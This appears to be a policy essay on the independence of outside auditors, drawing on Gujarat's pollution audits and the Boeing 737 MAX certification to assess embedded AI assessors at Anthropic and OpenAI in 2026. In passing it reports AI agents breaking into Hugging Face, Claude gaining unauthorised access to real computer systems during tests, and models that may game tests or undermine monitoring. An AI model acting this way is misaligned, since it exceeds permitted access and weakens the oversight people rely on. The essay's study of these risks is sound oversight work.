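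Outsiders can also misunderstand what they hear, and the reports themselves can be wrong. Flight recorders show that even senior pilots often misjudge how far their aircraft dropped in turbulence. In 2023 ASRS sent an alert about ground procedures at Charlotte airport, and the airport found that a controller had given a crew the wrong instructions. The alert was useful, but finding the cause took local knowledge. ASRS reduces such errors by employing experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics who can phone the reporter. An office for AI whistleblowers would need staff who understand how companies train and test models, and who are expensive to hire.

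The third worry is that workers who can go outside will stop telling their managers, who could fix a problem fastest. In the known cases, the six whistleblowers and the two OpenAI employees all went to their own organisations first. Airlines also forward internal reports to NASA, so the two kinds of channel can work together. But the whistleblowers and the OpenAI employees had little legal protection outside, and a generous reward for reporting to a regulator might lead workers to go there first. California could test whether outside channels reduce internal reporting by asking companies how many internal safety reports they received before and after SB 53 took effect, although a rise could mean either more trust or more problems.

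## What makes an outside auditor independent and legitimate?

A worker who takes a concern outside the organisation needs someone who will look into it honestly, and an outsider may not. In the Indian state of Gujarat, private auditors hired by factories to measure their pollution reported false results on a large scale. The same auditing firms reported much more truthfully when the factories no longer chose or paid them, and engineers repeated some of their measurements.

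### How factories bought good results

The High Court of Gujarat introduced the audits in 1996. Every year, factories that could pollute heavily had to hire an auditing firm, which visited in three seasons and took samples of wastewater and chimney gas. The firm sent its report to the factory and the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

The rules were strict on paper. Each audit team needed four members with scientific degrees and could audit at most 15 factories a year. A firm could not audit the same factory for more than three years in a row. The board could withdraw an auditor's certificate for a false report, and could cut off the water and electricity of a factory that submitted no audit.

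Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) estimated in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind of factory in their study, cost about 40,000 rupees ($800). Factories reported paying 24,000 on average, and both auditors and factories said that some reports cost as little as 10,000. At those prices, some auditors were probably not taking the measurements at all. Factories could shop around for a lenient auditor, so a reputation for strictness was bad for an auditor's business.

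### The experiment

The researchers worked with the regulator and included all 473 factories that qualified for these audits in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. For 2009 and 2010, they randomly assigned about half to a reformed system with four parts:

- The researchers chose each factory's auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
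- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the engineers', from 35,000 rupees for the least accurate quarter to 52,500 for the most accurate half.

Late in the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to some factories in the ordinary system. The researchers could then compare the reports from both groups of auditors with independent measurements.

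Ordinary auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates, a kind of air pollution, but the engineers found that 59% did. Nearly three-quarters of the auditors' readings were between 75% and 100% of the limit, compared with 19% of the engineers' readings. Auditors who made up a number seem to have picked one that would pass without attracting attention.

The table covers all the pollutants. The last row is a rough calculation that assumes auditors never failed a reading that was really within the limit.

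| | Ordinary audits | Reformed audits |
|---|---|---|
| Readings within the limit, according to the engineers | 56% | 62% |
| Readings within the limit, according to the auditors | 85% | 67% |
| Chance that an auditor's "pass" was true | 66% | 92% |

A pass from an ordinary auditor therefore raised the chance that a reading was within the limit only from 56% to 66%. That is weak evidence, like approval from the poorly informed outsider in the earlier Bayes' rule example.

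The reform cut false reports of compliance by about 80%, but auditors in the reformed system still placed 39% of particulate readings just below the limit, compared with 14% of the engineers' readings.

Some auditing firms, including 15 of the 34 active in 2010, worked under both systems at once. These firms reported compliance 18 percentage points less often at factories under the reformed system than at the others, so the improvement did not come only from more honest firms volunteering for the new system. An operator deciding whether to believe an auditor should probably consider the terms of the job before the auditor's character.

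### Cleaner water at the dirtiest factories

About six months after the last audits, the researchers measured pollution at both groups of factories and found it was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the reformed group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings typically vary). Most of the drop was in water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance.

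The share of readings within the limit rose by less than 3 percentage points, which could have been due to chance. The factories that cleaned up were mostly the worst polluters, probably because they had the most to fear. The regulator threatened closure or cut off the power in over 70% of cases where its own inspectors found pollution at more than ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where a factory was less than 50% over it.

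The auditors had no power to close a factory. Their reports seem to have reduced pollution where the regulator was likely to act on them, so an AI auditor's reports may have less effect if nobody who receives them has the power to act.

The size of the drop is uncertain because it depends partly on a few extremely dirty factories in the ordinary system. Capping the highest 1% of readings reduces the drop to 0.11 standard deviations. The researchers think the extreme readings were genuine, since other samples from those factories were also far above average. They tentatively estimate the reform's cost at $1,300 per factory and its benefits at $7,300.

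### What the experiment could not separate

Every factory in the reformed group got the whole package, because the sample was too small to test each part separately. The experiment therefore can't show whether ending factories' payments to their auditors would have been enough on its own.

Reported pollution in the reformed group jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation at the start of the second year, when the accuracy bonus began. The bonus may have caused the jump, but it began for all these auditors at once, so something else that changed at the same time could also explain it. There is also tentative evidence that auditors became more accurate at ordinary factories after the engineers had recently checked one of their other clients.

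Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on one another. If factories could still choose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would remain valuable despite the repeat measurements. If the fee were too low, a randomly assigned auditor couldn't afford to do the tests. Without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee and skip the tests.

Repeat measurements may be the hardest part of emissions auditing to copy for AI. Two teams with the same equipment can sample the same chimney and should get similar numbers. Two teams could also run the same test on an AI model, which would expose an auditor who had invented a result, but both could get the same answer from a test that missed the danger.

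The experiment lasted only two years. Over a longer period, the researchers warn, the engineers and auditors might have started to collude.

### When the reviewer works for the company

Gujarat's auditors at least worked for separate firms. In American aviation, many of the people who check a new aircraft work for its manufacturer. The FAA must approve the design, but it can authorise the manufacturer's employees to do much of the checking on its behalf. It has done this for more than 50 years because its staff is limited and the manufacturer's engineers know the aircraft well.

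*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, found that the FAA delegated 28 of 87 certification tasks for the 737 MAX to Boeing in 2013. By November 2016, four months before the agency approved the aircraft, it had delegated 79 of 91.

The 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the aircraft's nose down without a command from the pilots. It relied on a single sensor at a time. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on a Lion Air flight in October 2018 and an Ethiopian Airlines flight in March 2019. Both aircraft crashed, killing 346 people.

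The congressional staff found several cases in which Boeing employees who represented the FAA as reviewers did not pass important safety information to the agency, because no rule required them to. Some had raised the problems inside Boeing.

The Office of Inspector General (OIG), which audits the FAA's parent, the Department of Transportation, concluded that the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS, the 737 MAX's flight-control software, until after the plane's first crash. Boeing and the FAA had both followed the established certification process. The OIG also found that Boeing's arrangements did not ensure that its reviewers were independent enough.

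Boeing had evidence of the problem before the crashes. In November 2016 it surveyed more than 520 members of its certification unit. Of the reviewers who responded, 39% said they had experienced "undue pressure", and four in five of those had experienced it more than once. When a congressional committee asked about this in 2019, Boeing's chief executive pointed out that 97% of those surveyed understood how to report undue pressure, but employees who know how to report it may still be afraid to.

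### How much damage the pressure did

The survey does not show how often reviewers gave in. In 2020 the FAA alleged that Boeing managers outside the certification unit had put undue pressure on reviewers or interfered with them between September 2018 and May 2019, and it described a further case in February 2020. Yet the agency found that the unit had done its job properly, the Flight Safety Foundation reported. Boeing later agreed to pay $1.21 million to settle the two cases, according to the FAA.

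Delegation was also in place between 2010 and 2018, when American airlines had only one passenger death. The congressional staff acknowledge that not every problem with the 737 MAX came from delegation. Reviewers employed by a manufacturer may therefore be able to do honest work, but they did not have enough protection when that work was inconvenient. It is unclear how many safety problems went unreported as a result.

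Later reforms helped only partly. An expert panel's 2024 report to the FAA, which drew on more than 250 interviews, found that Boeing staff, including reviewers, questioned whether the company's reporting systems would protect them from retaliation. According to AviationPros' *FAA Panel Review Indicates Gaps in ‘Boeing’s Safety Journey’*, Boeing had reduced the opportunities for retaliation by reorganising the unit's management, but reviewers were still vulnerable through their salaries and their ranking for furloughs (temporary layoffs). The FAA agreed with all 53 of the panel's recommendations, according to its page for the *Review Panel’s Final Report on Organization Designation Authorizations* (2024).

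In September 2025, the FAA (2025) proposed $3.1 million in fines against Boeing for violations between September 2023 and February 2024. The agency found, among other things, that a Boeing employee had pressed a reviewer to sign off on a 737 MAX to meet the delivery schedule, although the reviewer had determined that the aircraft did not meet applicable standards.

The problem extends beyond Boeing. The Senate Commerce Committee describes a whistleblower who had to test GE engines on the FAA's behalf while also preparing them to pass. He said this "would cross a line that should not be crossed". At an AI company, an engineer who trained a model to pass a safety test and then certified the result would be in much the same position.

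Moving every reviewer to the FAA might not have solved the problem either. In a 2020 draft survey of the agency's safety staff, 56% of employees in the aircraft certification service thought outsiders had too much influence on the agency and that this affected safety. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure describes two cases in which senior FAA managers overrode their own technical experts in Boeing's favour. The FAA did not depend on Boeing for fees, so paying auditors from a public fund would not protect them from every kind of pressure.

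### Why people accept an auditor's verdict

An auditor can be independent without anyone accepting its right to judge. *Managing Legitimacy* (Suchman, 1995) reviews research on why people accept organisations and identifies three kinds of legitimacy. Pragmatic legitimacy depends on the audience's self-interest, while moral legitimacy depends on the belief that the organisation is doing what is right. Cognitive legitimacy comes from the organisation being easy to understand or so familiar that people take it for granted.

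A drone operator might accept an auditor for pragmatic reasons if its records could protect her from unfair blame, but she might change her mind if it found her at fault. Moral legitimacy should last better after an unwelcome verdict, because it depends more on how the auditor reached that verdict. This fits Tyler's survey of soldiers and police officers, in which those who thought their organisation's procedures were fair tended to see the organisation as legitimate.

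A fair procedure for an AI audit might include hearing from the people who use the system and letting the developer correct factual errors before the report is final. The auditor would also have to be free from the developer's control, or these steps would look like a formality. Publishing the auditor's methods, its fees and the limits on its access would help outsiders judge its fairness and independence. The auditor could do this even if military secrecy prevented it from publishing the results.

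Competence matters for all three kinds, because operators who use a system every day will quickly notice if an auditor does not understand it. But qualifications alone do not make a verdict believable. Gujarat's auditors needed scientific degrees, yet the regulator, the factories and the auditors agreed that the audit system produced unreliable information.

Gujarat also shows why an auditor needs someone to act on its findings. Factories went to court to abolish the audits, arguing in part that the regulator never followed up on them. The regulator thought the reports were too inaccurate to use. More accurate audits could solve this problem, but only if the regulator used them.

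Giving an auditor more power may make some people less willing to accept it. A company may welcome an auditor who gives advice but resist one who can stop a product launch, while an engineer worried about the launch may prefer the one who can stop it. An officer may accept an auditor's right to criticise a weapon but not its right to withdraw the weapon during a war. A claim that an auditor is "legitimate" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies who accepts the auditor and for what purpose.

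The FAA had a good deal of cognitive legitimacy, in that passengers boarded the 737 MAX without asking who had checked its software. The congressional staff think aviation's excellent safety record made Boeing and the FAA complacent and encouraged a culture that equated compliance with safety. AI auditors are too new for people to take them for granted, which may be an advantage while their methods are unproven.

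### Research on AI auditors

Researchers had identified many of these problems before the leading AI developers made their current agreements with auditors. For *Who Audits the Auditors?*, Costanza-Chock, Raji and Buolamwini (2022) catalogued 438 people and 189 organisations that audit algorithms or do closely related work. They also surveyed 152 people and interviewed ten leaders in the field.

One classification distinguishes audits by a company's own staff, by contractors, and by outsiders who have no contract with the company. Under this classification, Gujarat's "third-party" auditors were contractors. Outsiders without a contract are freer to criticise, but they often have to test a system without the company's help. A contractor may get better access but also face commercial pressure.

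Their recommendations included mandatory independent audits against clear standards, disclosure of the main findings, and a way to evaluate and perhaps accredit auditors. Many of the people they consulted worked in auditing and could benefit from mandatory audits. The recommendations may still be right, but a survey of the engineers and operators who rely on audits would be a useful check.

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) compared audits in other fields, including finance, health and the environment. It concluded that audits alone are unlikely to make AI developers accountable, and that their effect depends on how institutions choose auditors, give them access and respond to their findings. The Gujarat experiment supports this, since the auditors had the same legal duty to report accurately under both systems.

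### When trust rises faster than safety

Scharowski, Benk and colleagues (2023), in *Certification Labels for Trustworthy AI*, surveyed 302 people about AI in low-stakes and high-stakes situations. A label showing that an auditor had approved the system increased their trust and willingness to use it, especially when the stakes were high. In interviews, people said a label could ease worries about privacy but was less able to address concerns about performance.

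The West Point cadets likewise gave more weight to an adviser that had been extensively tested, though they did not know who had tested it.

Higher trust is useful only if the system is reliable enough to justify it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a program makes 1,000 recommendations and 50 are wrong. Analysts check 40% of the recommendations and catch every error they check, so 30 errors get through. An audit then leads the developer to fix some faults, and the number of wrong recommendations falls to 40. Reassured by the audit certificate, the analysts now check only 10%, and 36 errors get through, so the army makes more mistakes even though the program has improved.

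In this example, the audit would have had to cut the errors to 33 or fewer to offset the analysts' confidence. If the army had instead required the analysts to keep checking 40%, only 24 errors would have got through. The danger therefore depends partly on what an organisation lets its staff stop doing after an audit.

A certificate can also reassure people about something the auditor never examined. This danger was limited in Gujarat because hardly anyone believed the reports. It was greater with the 737 MAX, because airlines and pilots had good reason to rely on FAA approval. Boeing had also removed references to MCAS from material for pilots, so they did not know about the weakness and could not compensate for it.

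Asking people how much they trust a certified system cannot detect this problem. A better experiment would give operators some reliable systems and some unreliable ones, put certificates on a random selection of each, and count the mistakes the operators missed. The researchers could also tell some operators that the developer had chosen and paid the auditor. If those operators relied on the certificate as much as the others did, publishing the auditor's conflicts of interest might do little to protect them.

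### Do independent auditors know enough?

A developer could object, with some justification, that an auditor with no ties to the company will not understand its systems. Boeing's engineers knew more about the 737 MAX than the FAA did, and the FAA missed the flaw in MCAS partly because it misunderstood the system. If the FAA had taken back all 79 delegated tasks without hiring more specialists, it might have missed even more.

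But the arrangement partly caused the FAA's ignorance. Boeing's reviewers had no duty to report everything important they learned, and the Department of Transportation OIG blamed communication gaps and weak guidance. The FAA's engineers also struggled to find time for both certification and oversight. If Boeing's reviewers had had a duty to disclose and the FAA had had a larger staff, the regulator would have known more without being any less independent.

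Learning about a client also takes time. Gujarat's auditors spent about a day at a factory on each visit and used standard methods, so they were fairly easy to replace with one another. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments longer than a year may be better in more complex fields, such as financial auditing. An AI auditor might need months to learn how a developer trains its models, where it keeps test results and which engineers to ask.

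A long assignment also risks compromising an auditor's judgment. Some psychologists argue that auditors cannot stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. The Gujarat experiment showed that better incentives can make auditors more truthful, but it did not test auditors who had spent years working beside the people they judged. An auditor at an AI company might come to like the safety team, share its assumptions or hope for a job there.

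The engineers who checked Gujarat's auditors had experience measuring pollution, and their colleges were licensed for another class of factory, so they could never compete for the same clients. AI companies could divide the work in a similar way. One auditor would stay long enough to learn the system, and a second, with no prospect of work from the company, would repeat a random selection of the first auditor's tests. The second auditor would need to know less about the company, but enough to recognise when the first had chosen the wrong test.

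## How independent are today's frontier AI audits?

The outside auditors at Anthropic and OpenAI can publish findings that embarrass the companies, and METR did so several times in 2026. But the companies choose the auditors, decide most of what they see and can remove evidence from their reports. None of these auditors is known to have the power to delay a release. As of early December 2026, the European Commission, the EU's executive body, could examine a model without the developer's invitation and restrict its sale.

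### The agreements at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI, Dario Amodei and Sam Altman, each promised to let outsiders work inside their companies with "employee-like access". An outside reviewer who works in a company on roughly those terms is called an embedded assessor.

The first agreement, announced on October 15 in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), put a team from METR inside Anthropic. The team's six members use company equipment and workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Syzov (2026) quotes more of the terms. METR's staff can use about the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. Anthropic cannot veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions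 in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of how it builds its models. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified. Anthropic also works with SecureBio, which studies biological risks, and the consulting firm Accenture, but gives its other evaluators less access and more limited rights to publish.

On November 16, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors with narrower tasks:

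- Apollo Research has a team of six at OpenAI for four months. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), they are investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them and whether anyone could detect it.
- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at a task.
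- Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, has six weeks from early December to review OpenAI's own tests for behaviour such as deception.
- Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help monitor and debug training.

The table compares these agreements with the White House accord and the relevant European and Californian laws. "Unclear" marks an open question and does not mean "no".

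| Arrangement | Who chooses the auditor | Who pays | What it may see | Can staff talk in confidence? | Who controls publication | Can it delay a release? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic with METR | Anthropic | METR took no payment for its August to October work | Internal tools, much like Anthropic's own risk assessors | Staff may share information, but confidentiality is unclear | METR, subject to redactions | No known power |
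| OpenAI with Apollo Research | OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Not if OpenAI hasn't approved them; otherwise unclear | Apollo, subject to redactions | No known power |
| OpenAI with METR | OpenAI | Unclear | Records and saved versions from one training run | Unclear | METR, subject to redactions | No known power |
| OpenAI with Transluce | OpenAI, which also approves individual staff | No payment, but OpenAI covers computing costs | Some models, tests and transcripts | Unclear | Transluce, subject to redactions and a ban on results about internal-only models | No known power |
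| OpenAI with Goodfire | OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models | Unclear | Goodfire, subject to redactions | No known power |
| White House accord | The company | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |
| EU AI Act | The Commission | Public funds | Models the Commission decides to evaluate | Unclear, though the law protects some reports of breaches | The Commission | Yes, by restricting market access |
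| California's SB 53 | No audit required | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable | Not applicable |

Critics think OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's promise, and one of the assessors partly agrees. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the assessor's access as "not comparable" to an employee's. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, criticizes the very narrow scopes and points out that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Lama Ahmad of OpenAI replied that the company was giving assessors access to the tools and models that mattered most for checking key safety claims. OpenAI also told NPR that no standards exist yet for embedded assessments and that it expects to deepen its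 relationships with assessors.

A narrow scope is reasonable for a first attempt, provided readers know what the audit left out. The contracts provide for this fairly well. Transluce will publish what access it asked for, what OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. Apollo is also allowed to explain its limits. An engineer could at least tell from these reports that nobody had examined the system she was worried about.

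### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

METR's October review of Anthropic shows how much people can miss when they hear only an auditor's conclusion. In August, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argued that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe through misalignment, which means pursuing aims their developer did not intend. The argument has eight main claims, including that the models probably lack strong "covert capabilities", the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also claims that severe misalignment is very unlikely to be present throughout a model's behaviour without Anthropic knowing, and that if a model did misbehave, the company's monitoring and other safeguards would probably limit the damage. The report also includes Claude's review of the risk assessment, but Claude is Anthropic's own model and so not an outside reviewer.

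METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the internal version of that report, and the reviewers called it "relatively lightweight". They had agreed to do it before Anthropic announced the embedded arrangement, and on worse terms. Anthropic could redact any part of the review or veto its publication, but did neither. The reviewers say that after Anthropic's comments they made minor wording changes and improved some of their methodology, but did not change any conclusion.

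Their best guess was that Anthropic was right and the risk had been low in July. They based this mainly on the models' limited capabilities, and less on Anthropic's safeguards and its efforts to train the models to behave well.

The difference matters because capabilities are changing fast. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model has a 10% chance of having dangerous aims, that a model with such aims has a 1% chance of being able to carry out a catastrophic plan, and that the safeguards would then have a 50% chance of failing. The overall risk is 1 in 2,000. If the next model has a 20% chance of being able to carry out the plan, the risk rises to 1 in 100, even though its aims and the safeguards are no worse. An operator who remembered only that METR had found the risk low could be badly wrong about it within a few months.

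METR also judged the risk report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". The reviewers were not confident that the methods in use would detect a higher risk if there was one. As in the earlier Bayes' rule example, passing a test is weak evidence of safety if dangerous models pass it nearly as often as safe ones. Anthropic itself acknowledges that models may have stronger covert capabilities than it believes, and may realise more often than it thinks that they are being tested.

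The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. After reading them, METR thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic may have had a good reason for leaving them out, since an example of a monitoring failure could show someone how to cause another. Still, the omission made the safeguards look better than they were, and readers of the public report could not have corrected for this. They learned of the problem only because an outsider had seen both versions.

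The review is useful evidence about METR's independence, because Anthropic could have blocked it but let METR publish a harsh assessment of the company's evidence. The review is weaker evidence about Anthropic's safety, because its three reviewers read a document written by the company and could not check the document's accuracy.

METR (2026) had come to a similar view of an earlier report in May, when it reviewed Anthropic's argument that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, partly because of its own tests of the model, but said it would probably have disagreed based on the evidence in the original report alone. Anthropic had surveyed too few of its staff, asked questions that were too coarse, and counted one missing answer as a "no". METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report after the review.

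### What more access revealed

Before the embedded work, METR often had to judge models with little information. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using an ordinary API and 38 of METR's hardest tasks. It concluded that the model probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects that take several weeks. But the tasks were too easy to find the limit of the model's ability, and METR wanted more time, tests and information from Anthropic.

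METR got more of all three between August 12 and October 29. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of two and a half full-time people at Anthropic. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on computing power, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised by a figure nearer 1.3 or 3 times, and it guessed that AI was responsible for most of the acceleration.

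The public version of Anthropic's August report was more reassuring than the private one. Brinsa (2026) compares the two in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*. In the public version, Anthropic said AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators. The public statement was consistent with the private estimate, but left out how close the estimate was to two and how uncertain Anthropic was.

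METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but finds it plausible that the models had already crossed the early warning threshold Anthropic had set. A reviewer who could read only the public report would have had much less reason to suspect this.

Preparing for an outside reviewer can also make a company search its own records more thoroughly. In July, after searching about 141,000 transcripts, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. In August, while gathering transcripts for METR, its staff noticed a set that the search had missed and found a fourth incident in it. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then scanned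 about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. Anthropic might not have found the fourth incident if it hadn't had to send METR the files.

### Redactions and the British Parliament

The public still cannot check much of METR's work. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could state its overall conclusions freely, and it published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Some redactions were hard to describe without revealing what Anthropic wanted to hide.

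These redaction rights were also broader than the ones announced in October. For this assessment, Anthropic could redact any non-public information, not only information in a list of narrow categories. The work began in August, two months before the announcement, which may explain the difference. The next METR report will be a better test of the new terms.

In its October announcement, Anthropic justified secrecy by saying that some information could help malicious actors and that some, such as training details, was commercially sensitive. It described the redactions in METR's November report as aimed at information that could "accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but it could also be a safety reason, because if AI is advancing dangerously fast, publishing a method that speeds up research would make things worse.

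The argument is less convincing when the reader would keep the information secret. The House of Commons committee on business and science asked Anthropic for the full METR report in November 2026. On December 4, Anthropic's head of UK and Ireland, White (2026), refused because the material was sensitive, but accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work". The committee's chair, Byrne (2026), replied the same day, asked for a confidential copy by December 11, and wrote that Anthropic's reasoning reinforced concerns that AI companies put competition ahead of public safety.

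Anthropic might reasonably fear a leak, since a committee has many members and staff. But it could reduce that risk by, for example, letting two members read the report in a room without phones. A state that limits chemical weapons inspectors' access has to offer other proof of compliance, but nothing obliges Anthropic to do the same when it limits a parliament's access.

OpenAI's contracts allow redactions too. Apollo's terms, quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), let OpenAI ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not a finding that is merely unfavourable. Transluce has a stricter limit. It will examine at least one model that OpenAI uses only internally, but it cannot publish any results about such models. An employee who works with one of these models therefore could not learn from Transluce's public report whether the model is safe.

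The Safety and Security Committee, part of the OpenAI Foundation's board, will receive the full version of Transluce's findings. Transluce can also take disputes about access or redactions to the committee, which is above the managers Transluce deals with but still inside OpenAI's own structure.

### Can an engineer talk to the auditor?

Anthropic encourages staff to share information with METR's team as they would with colleagues who work on the same risks. The rule is generous, but it does not establish that conversations will stay private, and someone who criticises a manager may care more about that than about having permission to speak.

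OpenAI's rules are tighter. If an employee OpenAI has not pre-approved contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something. OpenAI says assessors may ask to speak to other employees.

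An engineer might know that a monitoring system was switched off for a week during training. If she is not on the approved list, Apollo must tell OpenAI about her approach before hearing the details, and the main effect is that the company learns who is worried. If she is on the list, Apollo can listen, but must then find the gap in the records or ask OpenAI to confirm it. This second rule protects readers from rumours and would probably improve the report.

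An unapproved engineer would also remember that OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Korbak, Wang and Balesni, in October. In *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, they told OpenAI's safety bodies that their former colleagues had become afraid to work with outsiders in ways that had been normal a few weeks earlier. The three have their own dispute with OpenAI, so their account needs support from current employees, but the contract discourages those employees from approaching an assessor on their own. Whistleblower law would not help them much, because it mostly protects reports to governments.

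### Money, friendship and access

The payment terms are better for independence than those of Gujarat's ordinary pollution audits, in which the factory paid the auditor. METR took no payment from Anthropic for its autumn assessment, although it used Anthropic's models for free. Transluce is also working without a fee, though OpenAI covers its computing costs.

Auditors can depend on a company in non-financial ways. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that an accountant with such ties might have to withdraw from an audit. He also considers METR too small for the job and objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority it gives METR.

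Gyges wrote in September, before Anthropic gave up its veto. METR's later reports are evidence against the idea that friendship has made it lenient, since it called Anthropic's evidence far from adequate and reported that most of its own best evidence was missing. Friendship could still influence which questions METR thinks of asking, and readers could not tell that from a critical report.

His objection about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic compares METR's team to the resident examiners that regulators place in large banks, but a bank cannot remove examiners it dislikes. METR could not have written either of its November reports without the access it had. Even an auditor that takes no money may hesitate to anger a company that controls the access it needs. The terms of these agreements do not show whether the companies would renew them after a seriously damaging finding.

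Goodfire's work at OpenAI resembles consulting more than auditing. According to Mowshowitz, its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, who will use them to improve safety, and OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion. Goodfire turned the offer down, which suggests it values its independence. But if Goodfire helps fix a training run, someone else should judge whether the result is safe.

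### What do the auditors measure against?

Even a fully independent auditor needs a standard to audit against, and the companies still write most of the standards. The August risk report lists changes Anthropic had made to its own safety policy since the previous report, including new thresholds for automated research and for biological and chemical weapons. The changes may have been improvements, but Anthropic did not need an outsider's consent to make them.

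OpenAI has also proposed rules for the auditors. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that the company published four areas for assessors to work on and seven principles, one of which gives developers time to fix a problem before an assessor publishes it. This delay makes sense for a flaw that criminals could exploit, but for other findings it mostly lets the company announce the solution along with the problem.

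Transluce will document the conditions it worked under using AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum that OpenAI did not write. This could help readers compare audits, but AEF-1 is a standard for audits rather than models, so a dangerous model could still pass an audit that fully met it.

In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, the AI risk researcher Cotra (2026) doubts that anyone can write an adequate safety standard yet. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a model might try to undermine human control, and a model may do well on a test because training taught it to game the test. She worries that the terms "auditing" and "verifying" imply more mature science than exists. If she is right, secrecy does even more harm, because other researchers cannot improve methods they are not allowed to see.

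Anthropic therefore has a substantial outside reviewer, but the review mostly uses the company's own standard and has no outside enforcement. Apollo, METR and Transluce, also outside reviewers, cover smaller parts of OpenAI's work under the same weak standards, and Goodfire only partly qualifies as a reviewer. Bad publicity can hurt both companies, but it can't compel them to withhold a model.

### The White House accord

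The accord extends outside auditing to companies that have not announced an arrangement like Anthropic's. Google and Meta had at least taken part in a trial, in which they, Anthropic and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*.

Companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump on September 29, 2026. On December 3, the White House said that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027, so auditors hired at the deadline could work for a month without the standards they are supposed to help uphold.

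Critics object that the accord does not define an auditor or independence. Some of them sell audits and would benefit from a definition that fits their business, but OpenAI's agreements illustrate why they have a point. Mowshowitz notes that OpenAI presents these agreements as fulfilling its commitments under the accord, and thinks this is plausibly true. If so, the same commitments cover both Apollo's investigation of whether models undermine their controls and Goodfire's help with training. Anthropic has its own test of independence, under which an evaluator should hold no shares in the company and not depend on it financially or operationally, but another signatory could choose a laxer test.

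So far, the accord's main outside check is a promise to hire a reviewer. The January standards might become an outside standard, depending on who writes them and who can change them. The commitments are voluntary, so if a company ignored them, the government would have to rely on persuasion or on its powers under other laws.

### Public powers in California and the EU

California has outside enforcement but does not require an outside reviewer. As enacted in 2025, its SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and disclose how far outside evaluators took part in assessing a model's catastrophic risks. A developer that used no outside evaluators could say so and still comply. Each company writes its own framework, and the state attorney general can seek penalties if the company breaks it.

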